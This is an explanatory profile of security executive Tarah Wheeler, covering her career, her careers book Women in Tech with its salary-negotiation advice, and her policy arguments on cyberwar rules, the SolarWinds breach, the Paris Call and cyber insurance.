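# Tarah Wheeler: Career, Book and Views on Cybersecurity Policy

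## Who is Tarah Wheeler, and what has her career been?

Tarah Wheeler (born 1979) is an American information security executive, company founder and writer on international cyber policy. She wrote *Women in Tech*, a careers book published in 2016, and a 2018 *Foreign Policy* cover story on the lack of rules in cyberwar. In 2024 she testified before a US Senate committee on how the government reviews major cyber incidents.

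She is now chief security officer of TPO Group (short for technology, policy and operations), a consulting firm that started in 2025. The firm works for critical industries and federal agencies, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* interview with her. She also runs her own company, Red Queen Technologies, and sits on the board of directors of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that campaigns for digital rights. In December 2025 she joined the University of Chicago's Harris Cyber Policy Initiative, which helps small water utilities defend themselves against hackers. She is also a doctoral student at Oxford.

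The fullest accounts of Wheeler's career are her own: a 2022 résumé, a shorter one from January 2026, and a biography on her website. EFF's board profile, *Tarah Wheeler*, uses much of the biography's text, so the two hardly count as separate evidence. Other institutions' pages about her are often years out of date.

### Political science first

Wheeler earned a bachelor's degree in international relations from Carroll College in Montana in 2001 and a master's in political science from Portland State University in 2004. Her master's thesis on the Cyprus conflict used prospect theory to analyse the Turkish Cypriot president's decisions. The theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people facing risk judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and will gamble more to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain.

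Neither degree is in computing. She also lists "Harvard (2019)" under education in her 2026 résumé, but she identified it in the 2022 version as an online certificate in managing cyber risk. Her technical training came mostly from work. In *Testimony*, Wheeler (2020) told Washington State senators that she started out building Pentium machines after school for her stepfather's computer repair company and had since been a Linux systems administrator and an architect of secure systems. She told SecurityWeek that she "fell backwards" into security and still thinks of herself as "a social scientist and writer" at heart.

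Wheeler led projects at Microsoft Game Studios on *Halo*, the science-fiction shooter series, and *Lips*, a karaoke game. This description comes from her own biographies, and she gives no dates for the work in either résumé.

The earliest dated roles in Wheeler's technology career are from 2012. That year she founded Red Queen and became chief executive of Fizzmint, a start-up she co-founded that made software to automate human-resources work. She stayed at Fizzmint until 2016. From 2012 to 2014 she was also a systems architect at Silent Circle, an encrypted communications company whose founders included Phil Zimmermann, the creator of the email encryption program PGP, and Jon Callas, who had worked on PGP's successors. Wheeler says in her 2022 résumé that she designed and set up the server for Silent Mail, the company's encrypted email service.

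Callas also gave her what she calls the best technical advice of her career. Fifteen minutes before a conference talk, her laptop would not display her slides, and she was frantically rebuilding its graphics drivers. Callas told her she was wasting her time, because her talent was for making people understand security. Most of her work since 2016 has at least partly involved doing that.

SC Media's *Reboot 2016 Thinkers* profile credits Wheeler with helping to found Hack The People, a technology mentorship scheme that grew out of LadyCoders, an earlier project for women programmers. In 2015 and 2016 she also taught information technology part-time at Seattle Central College.

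### Symantec and Splunk

Symantec, then one of the largest security software companies, hired Wheeler in 2016 as senior director of engineering and principal security advocate for its Website Security division. The press called her a "cybersecurity czar". Her engineering role was to advise on the division's system architecture and product plans, while as security advocate she was to talk to independent hackers and bring back research that, in her words, "isn't showing up on the corporate radar".

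Some people in the industry thought courting hackers was risky. In SC Media's *Trust exercise*, an article on the appointment, the market researcher Steve Morgan approved of the strategy and praised the choice of Wheeler, but warned that hiring the wrong hackers could do Symantec irreparable damage. Her projects that year included research on Bluetooth coffeemakers and on Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices that attackers used to knock websites offline. Symantec eliminated her post in August 2017, after about a year.

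From 2018 to 2019 she was head of offensive security and technical data privacy at Splunk, whose software searches and analyses computer logs. Offensive security means attacking an organisation's systems, with permission, to find the weak spots before a criminal does. The people who do it often call themselves a red team. Wheeler told the Washington senators that "offensive information security researcher" is how you pronounce "hacker" in front of a legislative committee.

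Wheeler earned professional certificates in mobile device security in 2019 and exploit research in 2020, both in offensive security. She then qualified in information systems auditing in 2022 and risk control in 2025. She told SecurityWeek that she was moving "more and more into risk and compliance".

### Red Queen, and why it sold to small businesses

Security compliance means showing that an organisation meets the security rules set by law, contract or an industry standard. Wheeler used to break into systems for a living, so compliance, which has a reputation as paperwork, was an unusual move. She explains it in terms of social science, telling SecurityWeek that compliance policy "is how you make 50,000 people behave slightly better". She also thinks attackers make good compliance officers because they can see how people will get around a rule.

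In 2016 SC Media described Wheeler's Red Queen Technologies as an outsourced web development service for website owners on a budget. By the early 2020s she was running a compliance business called Red Queen Dynamics, whose customers were managed service providers, the outside firms that small companies pay to run their computers. In *Tarah Wheeler on helping small businesses boost their security*, a post on the blog of the password-manager company 1Password, 1P_jess explained that Red Queen Dynamics helped these providers streamline security and compliance for clients that typically had no IT department.

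Selling through the provider makes sense because a dental practice with eight staff, for example, has nobody to read a security standard but may well have a contractor who looks after its machines. That contractor has dozens of similar clients. The company also told providers that the product would help them keep customers by giving them good news to share about a client's progress. Otherwise, the client might hear from them only when something broke.

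Wheeler focused on small businesses because they often cannot get the tools and resources that large companies have. In *Episode 96* of a Center for Internet Security podcast, she discussed the "cyber-underserved" and how to make continuous compliance practical for them. Continuous compliance replaces the annual rush before an audit with regular checks through the year. The episode also covered satisfying several overlapping security frameworks, which is hard even for a company with a compliance department.

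It is unclear how Red Queen Technologies and Red Queen Dynamics are related, because Wheeler has given two different accounts and at least one must be incomplete. In 2022, Wheeler listed them as one business under two names, "Red Queen Tech" from 2012 to 2021 and Red Queen Dynamics after that. Wheeler's January 2026 résumé lists only Red Queen Technologies, continuously from 2012 to the present.

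Red Queen Dynamics has probably stopped trading, at least under that name. It last appears in a dated record on 31 January 2025, when Wheeler represented it at a legislative hearing. Her biography, as of June 2026, mentions only Red Queen Technologies, and SecurityWeek's 2026 interview describes her as still working there. The security advisory firm IANS, where she has been a faculty member since 2024, still lists her as chief executive of Dynamics in its profile, *Tarah Wheeler*, but this is weak evidence because the profile also gives her a fellowship that ended in 2025. Wheeler has not explained the change in either résumé. Dynamics may have closed, or it may just have gone back to its old name.

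### Four fellowships and an unfinished doctorate

In 2017 Wheeler began a second career in policy research, alongside her first, as a fellow at New America, a Washington think tank. She was a fellow there until 2022, first in cybersecurity policy and then in international security. She says she led a project with the Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative on cybersecurity capacity building, or helping countries acquire the skills and institutions to handle attacks. SecurityWeek describes the fellowship very differently, as covering extremist groups, drones and US special forces, but that seems to describe the remit of New America's whole security programme. New America's *Tarah Wheeler* profile confirms that she is a former fellow.

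In 2020 Wheeler went to Oxford as a Fulbright Scholar in cyber security, under the US-UK exchange programme. The Centre for the Resolution of Intractable Conflict hosted her for the 2020 to 2021 award. She names the field of the award but no research project. Her articles from that academic year are about NATO, acts of war in cyberspace and the security of the vaccine supply chain. She still calls herself a Fulbright Visiting Scholar in her current biography, although she lists the award as ending in 2021 in both résumés.

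From 2020 to 2022, she was a Cyber Project Fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs. Her main work there, with the security specialists Rob Knake and Adam Shostack, was on what cybersecurity could learn from aviation accident investigation. During those years she was also contributing cybersecurity editor at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Wheeler then joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank and membership organization, as Senior Fellow for Global Cyber Policy, a post she held from 2022 to 2025. During that time she wrote policy papers, gave her Senate testimony, and in 2024 moderated a keynote on technology diplomacy at the RSA security conference with Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyber issues. Many web pages still call her a current fellow, possibly because the Council elected her a life member in 2023, but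 both EFF and Wheeler say the fellowship ended in 2025.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tarah Wheeler* page lists her as a doctoral student from October 2020, with no end date. She studies social data science, specializing in machine learning and natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In 2022 she expected to finish in 2024, and in January 2026 she expected to finish that year. Her biography still described her as a doctoral candidate in June 2026, so she had apparently not finished by then.

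### Digital rights work

Wheeler joined EFF's advisory board in 2020 and later its board of directors, where she chairs the audit committee and serves on the governance committee. Her 2026 résumé gives 2024 as the year she became a director. She also founded the charity poker tournament that EFF has held every year since 2022 at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. She plays in the World Series of Poker.

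Wheeler has testified in Washington State for a right-to-repair law, which requires manufacturers to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, tools and documentation. Manufacturers had objected that this would make devices less secure. Wheeler answered in 2020 that replacing a phone's screen is not the same as breaking its encryption and does not expose the owner's private data. She testified for later bills in 2022 and 2025. Her résumé lists both appearances as State Senate testimony, but the Washington State House of Representatives' *House Bill Report HB 1810* (2022) and *House Bill Report HB 1483* (2025) place them before House committees. The governor signed the 2025 bill into law that May (Washington State House Democrats, *Governor Signs Landmark Right to Repair Bills into Law*, 2025).

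### Water utilities: from volunteers to paid monitoring

Her newest policy post is with DEF CON Franklin, a project that DEF CON, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association launched in late 2024. It is named after Benjamin Franklin, who started the first volunteer fire department in America. The project originally sent volunteer security experts to small water utilities, where they changed default passwords, turned on multifactor authentication, mapped the network and wrote plans for responding to an attack, which almost none of the utilities already had.

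The volunteers then left but stayed reachable by phone. By mid-2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported, Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of those utilities. Other outlets report about 450 volunteers, but that is how many people signed up. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and 91% of them serve fewer than 10,000 people each. Franklin had enough willing hackers, but a town with two or three employees has little time to act on advice, and some utilities dropped out because they had to deal with lead pipes or chemical contamination first.

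Free offers from security companies had not solved this either. Jake Braun, the former White House cyber official who co-founded Franklin, called such services "free like a puppy". Franklin's researchers found most of them useless to small utilities, because the free product needed an expensive device to run on or an expensive consultant to read its output.

So Franklin turned to a managed security service provider, a company that continuously watches its clients' networks and deals with threats. Water Online's *Harris Cyber Policy Initiative Taps Top Hacker To Design New Security Model* (2025) announced on 22 December 2025 that Wheeler would direct the research behind a version for rural water utilities. As with Red Queen, the organisations that need protecting have no security staff, and the plan is to reach them through a provider that serves many like them. According to The Record's *Cyber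 volunteer effort for small water utilities announces new MSSP effort*, Wheeler knew many of the existing providers and was helping to bring them in.

The service launched on 7 August 2026, during a wave of attacks on water systems in about a dozen states. Officials suspected Iran was behind the attacks. Five commercial providers take part. Cybersecurity Dive described how the service works. Franklin pays the providers, and utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people get the monitoring free. When the software on a utility's network detects an attack or a weakness, the provider alerts the utility and sends a report. The utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a Franklin volunteer. Volunteers also connect utilities to the service, which had turned out to be one of the most expensive steps. The providers pass what they learn about threats to a new Water Watch Center at the National Rural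 Water Association, which shares it more widely.

The utility therefore gets constant monitoring instead of a few visits. But monitoring products built for office networks may miss the attacks that matter most, in which an intruder goes straight to the controllers that run pumps and valves. Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group says in SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) that the service has significant value "only if it has visibility into the operational environment". Funding is also a weak point. Craigslist founder Craig Newmark provided the seed funding, and Franklin has enough money to continue at its present size, but Braun wants to add tens of thousands of utilities and says the federal government will eventually have to pay.

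It is hard to tell how much of the design is Wheeler's. The idea predates her involvement. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August 2025 that the National Rural Water Association was already designing a similar pilot. The Record reported that she was joining full time in December, but the announcement that same week described her as the current chief security officer at TPO Group, and she does not list the Chicago post in her January résumé or her June biography. Braun spoke for Franklin at the launch. Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Record's *Water utilities group partners with DEF CON offshoot for Water Watch Center* mentioned Wheeler.

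## What does her book Women in Tech say, and how was it received?

*Women in Tech* is a careers guide for women who work in technology or want to. The Seattle publisher Sasquatch Books released it on 29 March 2016 under Wheeler's name at the time, Tarah Wheeler Van Vlack. She was then running Fizzmint.

The book grew out of LadyCoders. In 2012 Wheeler and two co-founders raised more than $25,000 on Kickstarter for weekend seminars that taught women how to get a programming job, not how to program. Some feminists attacked the project for helping women fit into a corrupt system. Wheeler told Halverson (2013), in *Tarah Wheeler Van Vlack Fights for Women in Tech*, that she had expected trolls but not people who were "deeply angry that we weren't going far enough". She had the same argument over the book.

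### From Kickstarter to a publisher

Wheeler launched a Kickstarter campaign for the book in January 2015 with a goal of $28,800, and 772 backers pledged $32,226. She then intended to publish it herself and use much of the money to pay her contributors, according to Seattle Weekly's *Can anyone address the subject of women in technology* (2015). She told Microsoft's *Women in Business and Technology* podcast in 2017 that she had turned to crowdfunding because "nobody thought that there was a market for it", and that a thousand advance sales will "perk up a publisher's ears". She had somewhat fewer than a thousand, but the campaign probably helped persuade Sasquatch to publish the book.

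The book also attracted a lot of abuse. In February 2015 Wheeler and her contributors held a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Hostile commenters flooded it and voted the serious questions down out of sight. Wheeler told Larson, in *Meet the woman writing the book on women in technology*, that she suspected supporters of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in video games. One of its main targets, the game developer Brianna Wu, was writing a chapter. Other women turned Wheeler down because they were too scared. She says in the book that she took legal and financial advice on what to do if a contributor died because of her advocacy.

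### Advice chapters and life stories

In *Women in Tech* (2016), Wheeler mixes her chapters of advice with autobiographical chapters by other women. Her chapters roughly follow the course of a career, from résumés and interviews through pay, family and mentoring to becoming an executive and starting a company. Esther Dyson, a technology investor, wrote the foreword. Seven contributors tell their stories under labels such as "the gamer" (Wu), "the hacker" (the security researcher Keren Elazari) and "the parent" (Katie Cunningham, who teaches the programming language Python). The book ends with a bonus chapter for men on how to help.

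Wheeler told Microsoft's podcast that earlier books on the subject had come from outside observers or people in non-technical roles, such as marketing, whereas every contributor to hers was an engineer or developer.

### A script for the salary talk

Wheeler wants candidates to rehearse their lines before they negotiate, because someone who is flustered and eager to please will otherwise give in. GeekWire published her four tactics in a 2016 excerpt from the book, and she also described them in an article, *How to negotiate the gender pay gap in tech*. Each tactic is a reply to something a recruiter is likely to say or do.

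1. **The recruiter asks what salary she expects.** Wheeler's rule is never to name a number first. If the candidate's figure is higher than the employer's, she looks unreasonable, and if it is lower, she will be underpaid for as long as she stays. Instead she should say that the offer will tell her a lot about the company, that she wants to compare it with her other offers, and that she is happy to wait a day for it. Wheeler counts a grandfather's offer of $50 to clean out the garage as another offer.
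2. **The recruiter makes an offer.** She should never accept the first one. The reply is "That's a great place to start!" Wheeler calls this moment "minute zero in the gender pay gap", because she believes men assume that a salary is negotiable while women say thank you. She expects the employer to give way because starting again is expensive. By her estimate, finding and recruiting one top developer costs more than $30,000.
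3. **The recruiter says the salary is not negotiable.** The candidate accepts that the company has a fixed pay band and asks for things outside it, such as stock options, two days a week at home, or a transit pass in place of a parking space. Wheeler makes an exception for government jobs, where she says there is no negotiating.
4. **The recruiter says this is the average market rate.** The candidate answers that she wants the job because the company is extraordinary, and that she doubts it wants average developers. She then cites a salary at least 20% higher. The recruiter has to call her average to her face or offer more.

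Wheeler keeps the scripts cheerful, and her candidate never says no, because she acknowledges research showing that women who negotiate can be penalized for seeming harsh. Her evidence that this works is mostly her own experience, which includes, by her count, more than a thousand interviews. In one of them, a bored interviewer looked up when she said "a great place to start" and returned the next day with an offer 10% higher than she had hoped for.

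Her first rule is the most doubtful, because she doesn't account for the possibility that a high opening figure might raise the offer. The chief executive of the company Zinc, writing in Quartz, advised women to decide on a minimum and ask for well above it, for example $70,000 if they would settle for $60,000.

Wheeler has also claimed far too much for the method. In Seattle Weekly's *Tarah Wheeler Van Vlack on how women can start owning tech* (2016), she said, without citing a study, that about 90% of the wage gap would disappear if women followed the first two rules. In Dice's *Why Negotiation Skills Are Vital for Women in Tech*, she put the effect of not negotiating at 82 cents on the dollar, but that is roughly what American women earned overall for each dollar men earned. That gap also reflects differences in jobs and hours, which a script for salary talks cannot change.

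### Networking, hugs and poker

Wheeler treats networking as something to practise too. She tells readers what to do at each type of meetup and what to try to get out of it. She describes a "professional hug", halfway between a handshake and an embrace, to use on business contacts who have had too much to drink. She also says that interests outside work can help, and that poker can be useful in business the way golf is.

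In a section called "Be Findable", Wheeler argues that keeping quiet online does little to protect a woman, because a stalker can find her details anyway, and it hides her from people who might hire her. But she told Microsoft's podcast that young women joining open-source projects, where volunteers write software together in public, should start with a gender-neutral name and picture. When she was identifiable as a woman, she spent much of her time proving that she had read the manual. "It's a timesaver and it sucks, but it's a hack," she said. Once a woman has contributions to show an interviewer, she can start to build a reputation under her own name.

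She recommends professional certificates for a similarly tactical reason. If six men and one woman apply for a job and only the woman has a security certificate, anyone on the hiring panel who already wants to choose her can cite the certificate as a reason to hire her.

### The puzzle in the margins

The book also contains a chain of cryptographic puzzles. Wheeler (2020) explained in *Yes, there was a hidden epic cryptographic puzzle story inside my book* that the idea arose because chapters were to open on right-hand pages, which left some left-hand pages empty. The publisher asked whether she had anything to put there. She recruited Ryan Clarke, who designs puzzles for DEF CON, and the game designers Mike Selinker and Gaby Weidling. Weidling arranged the puzzles into a continuous story.

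The trail starts on the cover, which is embossed with working Python code. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, wrote the code after Wheeler asked him by email.

A team of four sent Wheeler the solution on 11 July 2019, a little over three years after publication. Their prizes were cipher wheels, devices for encoding and decoding messages, each made of about five ounces of silver. Jon Callas, her former colleague at Silent Circle, worked on the cryptography for them.

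Techdirt's *Five Years Later, Team Solves Puzzles In Women In Tech Book* (2020) reported that Wheeler had revealed the hidden puzzles, but their existence was never much of a secret. Sasquatch advertises them in its description of *Women in Tech*, which names the three designers and invites readers to run the code. The description credits the code only to "a distinguished anonymous contributor", so van Rossum's part was a surprise, as were the connecting story and the silver. Wheeler wrote that the puzzles were the only part of making the book that she purely enjoyed.

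### Should women change, or employers?

Wheeler's advice is for women whose employers may never improve, but she does not think women are the cause of the problem. GeekWire reported that she said in her Kickstarter video that no "vast conspiracy" was keeping women out of technology, and blamed "an unconscious social bias" instead. She called the book "a referendum on moderation", meaning a middle way between people who say women just need to toughen up and people who want to burn the system down.

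When the book came out, women held 25–27% of computer-related jobs in the United States (West, 2016, *Women Still Play a Small Role in the Tech Industry. Why?*). Wheeler told West that plenty of women were interested in technology but left in mid-career because nobody mentored them or gave them opportunities. Dice cited a Clayman Institute study that found technology companies lost 41% of their female employees after ten years, compared with 17% of the men.

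She explained the point on Microsoft's podcast with invented numbers. She imagined five million boys and five million girls setting out towards technology careers, with girls half as likely as boys to continue at each stage, from choosing a degree to becoming a director. If a huge campaign raised the number of girls at the start by half, the number at the end would also rise by half, so two women running large technology companies would become three. Wheeler concluded that this changes "absolutely nothing". That is an exaggeration, but her arithmetic does support working on the later stages, because if girls became as likely as boys to continue at just one of them, the two female chief executives would become four.

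This is close to the view of Elissa Shevinsky, a start-up founder who edited *Lean Out*, a 2015 collection of essays about sexism in the industry. In an extract published in Metro Silicon Valley, she wrote that "the problem isn't women, it's tech culture". She argued that companies like to blame a shortage of trained women because it spares them from fixing how they recruit women and treat the ones they already have. The same could be said of blaming a shortage of women who negotiate. The Zinc executive said in Quartz that every man she had negotiated with at her last three companies asked for more, compared with perhaps one woman in ten. She had no incentive to improve an offer that a woman had already accepted, so she paid men more for the same work. She taught negotiation as a stopgap and wanted companies to stop letting it decide pay.

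Shevinsky nevertheless endorsed Wheeler's book, and the two women launched Hiring Goggles, a plan to sell employers training videos on subjects such as hiring a first female programmer. Speed (2016) reported in *Against the "pipeline problem"* that its Kickstarter campaign had missed its target but that they were talking to some larger companies. Shevinsky also had advice for women themselves, telling them in Metro Silicon Valley's *'Lean Out' Urges Women to Create Their Own Culture in Silicon Valley* to set up their own workplaces.

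In March 2016, Seattle Weekly's interviewer told Wheeler he worried that such advice "put the onus on women". She answered that companies did not care and "only women can solve this problem". She said she had tried about five times to get companies to work together on it, but the large ones would only pay for internal schemes they could put in a press release. "I don't have a better solution than that," she said of her advice.

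That is a reasonable defence of writing the book, because a woman who negotiates an extra $10,000 has the money now, whatever her employer does later. But the defence doesn't answer the objection, because the employer can still underpay the next woman who doesn't ask. Wheeler also gave up one way of putting pressure on employers, since she warned women privately about bad companies but would not name them in public. She said that shaming the worst companies lets the merely bad ones feel better about themselves. In the same interview, she laughed at Amazon's report that it had no gender pay gap but declined to comment on it.

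The chapter for men was meant to reach people who could change a workplace, but Wheeler told Microsoft's podcast that men mostly did not read the book. About a hundred men had asked her to sign a copy, and she thought perhaps five of them wanted it for themselves. Many of the others were buying it for their daughters.

### Reviews and the "best-selling" label

Library Journal gave the book a starred review in April 2016. Its reviewer, the librarian Jane Scott, called it "the essential handbook for women in technology" and noted that Wheeler also suggests what needs to change in the working environment. That autumn, students at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a class based on the book through DeCal, a programme of student-run courses. The class is therefore better evidence of student interest than of academic approval. A Korean translation was published in 2017.

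Readers have mostly liked the book. On Goodreads, about 69% of some 490 ratings are four or five stars, although the reviewers include a Kickstarter backer and one of the contributors. One woman wrote that the book had kept her in the industry at the ten-year point, when many leave. A reader in Kansas, however, said that Wheeler's rule against wearing a suit to an interview would have been disastrous outside the start-up world. Another objected that Wheeler says taller people earn more and then advises women to dress to look taller. A third found her "tone deaf" on parental leave because she described the career penalty for mothers without proposing that employers change it.

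Wheeler calls the book "best-selling" in her current biography. In her résumé, she bases this on an Amazon ranking, and in her 2020 post about the puzzle she said the book was often between the top 10 and the top 100 of Amazon's career guides and was number one that week. The label is therefore fair only in a narrow sense, because a category ranking compares books on one subject over a short period, and a book can lead a small category without selling many copies. Wheeler gives no sales total. She estimated in 2017 that she had signed 10,000 copies, which would be a lot for a specialist careers guide, but in the same conversation she called the book an "underground bestseller that no one's ever heard of". She said this was because women hid it from their bosses and would not review it under their own names, in case they seemed to want to leave.

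## What has she argued about cyberwar and AI?

Wheeler's best-known argument is that governments need agreed limits on what they may do to civilians through computers. She made it in "In Cyberwar, There Are No Rules", a September 2018 essay for *Foreign Policy*. Her proposed remedy, "digital Geneva Conventions", appears in the essay's full headline, which is listed in the Benton Institute's *No Rules in Cyberwar* (2018). Her later articles discuss what counts as war and who should write the rules, two problems that any such agreement would face.

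### What a digital Geneva Convention would do

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect people who are not fighting or can no longer fight, such as civilians, prisoners and the wounded. A digital version would protect civilians from cyberattacks by states. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had popularised the idea in a 2017 speech. He wanted governments to promise not to attack critical infrastructure, and to report software flaws to the manufacturer instead of hoarding them for their own hackers. He also proposed an independent body to investigate attacks and name the state responsible.

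Wheeler's essay emphasized diplomacy. *In Cyberwar, There are No Rules* (ormm1, 2022), a short review for a University of St Andrews project on peace, noted that she treats diplomacy as a means to cybersecurity and supports a "multi-stakeholder approach". Such an approach gives companies, engineers and campaign groups a say alongside governments.

In Brookings' *The danger in calling the SolarWinds breach an 'act of war'* (2021), she was more specific about where to draw the line. She defined cyberwarfare as using computers for an operation "intended to have a kinetic effect", meaning a physical effect, such as shutting down a power grid, crashing an aircraft or interrupting a hospital's work. She added that cyberwarfare against civilians, and especially against health facilities, can be a war crime. She classes listening in on a foreign government's computers separately, as espionage. A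 convention that followed her definition would therefore protect hospitals and power stations from sabotage but would not restrict spying.

### Are there really no rules?

The headline of the 2018 essay is too strong. A group of government experts at the United Nations, including Americans and Russians, had agreed by 2013 that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace. In 2015 the group added eleven cyber norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave. Under one of them, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual*, a long study by legal experts, also covered how existing law applies to cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia sponsored it, and the second edition came out in 2017.

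Wheeler relied on that manual herself in the SolarWinds article, where she wrote that acts of destruction on foreign shores "belong under the laws of war". So by 2021, at least, she clearly thought some rules existed.

A more modest version of her argument, that a treaty could fill some gaps in the existing rules, is easier to defend. The UN norms are voluntary, and the *Tallinn Manual* is a study that no state has signed. The experts who wrote it could not agree on some basic points, such as whether wiping a civilian database counts as an attack on an object if the machines still work. Most of the law of war also applies only during armed conflict, and states hack each other constantly in peacetime.

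It is much less clear that a treaty would change anyone's behaviour. Russia's expert joined the consensus on the UN norms in the summer of 2015, and that December Russian hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine.

Attribution, or working out who carried out an attack, is another difficulty. States hack in secret and deny it afterwards, so a victim may be unable to prove who broke the rules. But some attackers are identified. In June 2017 destructive software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, and within eight months the American and British governments had publicly blamed the Russian military. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020, but imposing a penalty was harder because Russia does not hand over its own citizens for trial.

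The Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026), an account of that year's NATO-sponsored conference on cyber conflict, lists deterrence and attribution among the persistent problems that researchers discussed there. In particular, governments still struggle to turn technical evidence about an attacker into an effective political response.

Wheeler partly answered this in her SolarWinds article, where she took Russia's responsibility as established and called for economic sanctions, which a government can impose without proving its case in court. That works for the United States, which has powerful intelligence agencies and a currency that other countries need. In a convention with a hundred members, an accusing country would need evidence that the other ninety-nine could accept, and Wheeler did not explain in the article where it would come from. Smith's independent investigators were meant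 to provide it, but governments never set up such a body.

### Who should write the rules?

In 2022 Wheeler argued that companies had taken over a job that belonged to diplomats. She made the case with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and fellow at Harvard, in *When Corporate Interests and International Cyber Agreements Collide*, published in The Cipher Brief (Schneier and Wheeler, 2022). They criticised the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a declaration of nine principles that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched in 2018. Microsoft, the Finnish company F-Secure and a research centre in Florence had chaired its working group on international norms, and the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had co-chaired another group.

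Schneier and Wheeler compared this with putting Boeing or Northrop Grumman in charge of the US-Soviet nuclear arms talks in the 1970s. The companies were negotiating the rules that would govern their own products.

They blamed the American government for letting it happen. In their account, officials did not think of the internet as real geopolitics, and the State Department had lost most of its cyber specialists during the Trump years. The White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the military's Cyber Command were also competing for control of cyber policy. Leaving diplomacy to industry suited all of them because it threatened nobody's budget. Their criticism was already slightly out of date when the article appeared, because the State Department had opened a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy a month earlier.

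Schneier and Wheeler also made the Paris Call sound weightier than it is. They wrote that it imposes obligations on signatories, but *US and EU join Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace* (Hendrix, 2021) reports that the White House described it as "a voluntary commitment". *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, from the German Marshall Fund, explains that Macron addressed the declaration to everyone active in cyberspace, with states encouraged to work with companies and civil society. Companies had therefore not captured a negotiation between governments. By May 2022, 81 countries and 706 companies had signed. Governments meanwhile kept negotiating norms among themselves at the United Nations, which Schneier and Wheeler did not mention.

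The conflict of interest they described is real, though. A software company has good reason to want limits on states that exploit flaws in its products, but much less reason to want penalties for selling flawed products.

The article is in some tension with Wheeler's 2018 essay. She and Schneier complained that corporations were framing the debate "down to the words and the concepts", citing Smith's phrase "Digital Geneva Convention" as their example. She did not mention that she had presented the same phrase to *Foreign Policy*'s readers four years earlier.

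Her underlying position changed less than this suggests. In 2022 she still did not want governments to decide everything alone, and she and Schneier called the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, "moribund and ponderous" because governments run it. They wanted State Department officials with technical expertise to negotiate, perhaps starting with a UN treaty on cybercrime. The treaty the UN adopted in December 2024 deals with criminals and electronic evidence, so it is not a digital Geneva Convention.

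### Was SolarWinds an act of war?

The SolarWinds breach, discovered in December 2020, tested Wheeler's distinction between war and espionage. Russian hackers had broken into the server that the Texas company SolarWinds used to send out updates to Orion, a program for managing networks. They added a backdoor to an update, and customers, including much of the federal government, installed it along with the legitimate fixes. Wheeler compared SolarWinds to a dairy where someone swaps a few cows for goats and nobody notices until a customer allergic to goat milk drinks the milk.

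Senators from both parties asked whether this was an act of war. Wheeler answered that it was a wiretap and that, as far as she could tell, it had not done "one dollar of physical damage" or hurt anyone. She also argued from her own experience of breaking into systems that an intruder who reaches a computer full of secrets has no reason to switch it off. In that position, her approach is to "quietly listen—for as long as I possibly can".

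She worried that the wrong label would lead to the wrong response, since a military response would be appropriate only to an act of war. She also feared more surveillance at home, and cited the Internal Security Act of 1950 as a precedent. Congress passed it over President Truman's veto after learning how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the government, and in Wheeler's view it did far more to oppress Americans than to stop espionage. She called the consequences of that spying "token at best". That is fair only of the consequences for Moscow, because the United States executed two of the people she names, Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

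Instead she wanted carefully targeted sanctions, with the State Department and other civilian agencies in the lead. At home she wanted officials to stop asking how the hackers got in and start asking, "How do we know they're all the way out?" That was unusually hard to answer because the hackers had targeted the software that controls who is allowed on a network, including the people sent to clean it up. The Biden administration announced sanctions in April 2021, partly over SolarWinds.

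Most specialists agreed with her about the label "act of war". Breaking Defense's *Calling SolarWinds Hack 'Act Of War' Just Makes It Worse* (2020) had already quoted several who called the breach an intelligence disaster and thought that talk of war would make the security problem harder to solve.

The label has legal consequences too. "Act of war" is a political phrase. The UN Charter instead uses "armed attack", and a state that suffers one may use force in self-defence. Below that level, a state that has suffered a breach of international law may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. Chatham House's *The SolarWinds hack* explains that pure espionage would permit neither, because the US Department of Defense does not itself regard such spying as a violation of international law. The sanctions Wheeler proposed avoid the problem, since a state generally needs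 no legal justification to restrict its own trade and banking.

Vindman (2021), in *Is the SolarWinds Cyberattack an Act of War?*, took the opposite view, arguing that the law on cyberattacks is so poorly defined that the breach was an act of war if the United States said it was. He has a point about how governments behave, but if the victim alone decides, the law limits nobody, and Russia could claim the same right whenever it found American spies in its networks.

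A weakness of Wheeler's definition is that it depends on what the attacker intends, while a victim usually sees only that someone has got in. A backdoor that lets an intruder copy files may also let the intruder delete them. The lack of damage by early 2021 therefore did not prove that the Russians had planned none. It was still the better basis for a response, because a military reply to a mere possibility could do so much harm.

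### Why insurers care about the word

In 2022 Wheeler and Josephine Wolff, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, wrote about why insurers may refuse to pay for losses from a cyberattack. Property policies have long excluded losses from war, because a war can harm so many customers at once that no insurer could pay them all. If a state's cyberattack counts as war, the victim may have to cover its own losses.

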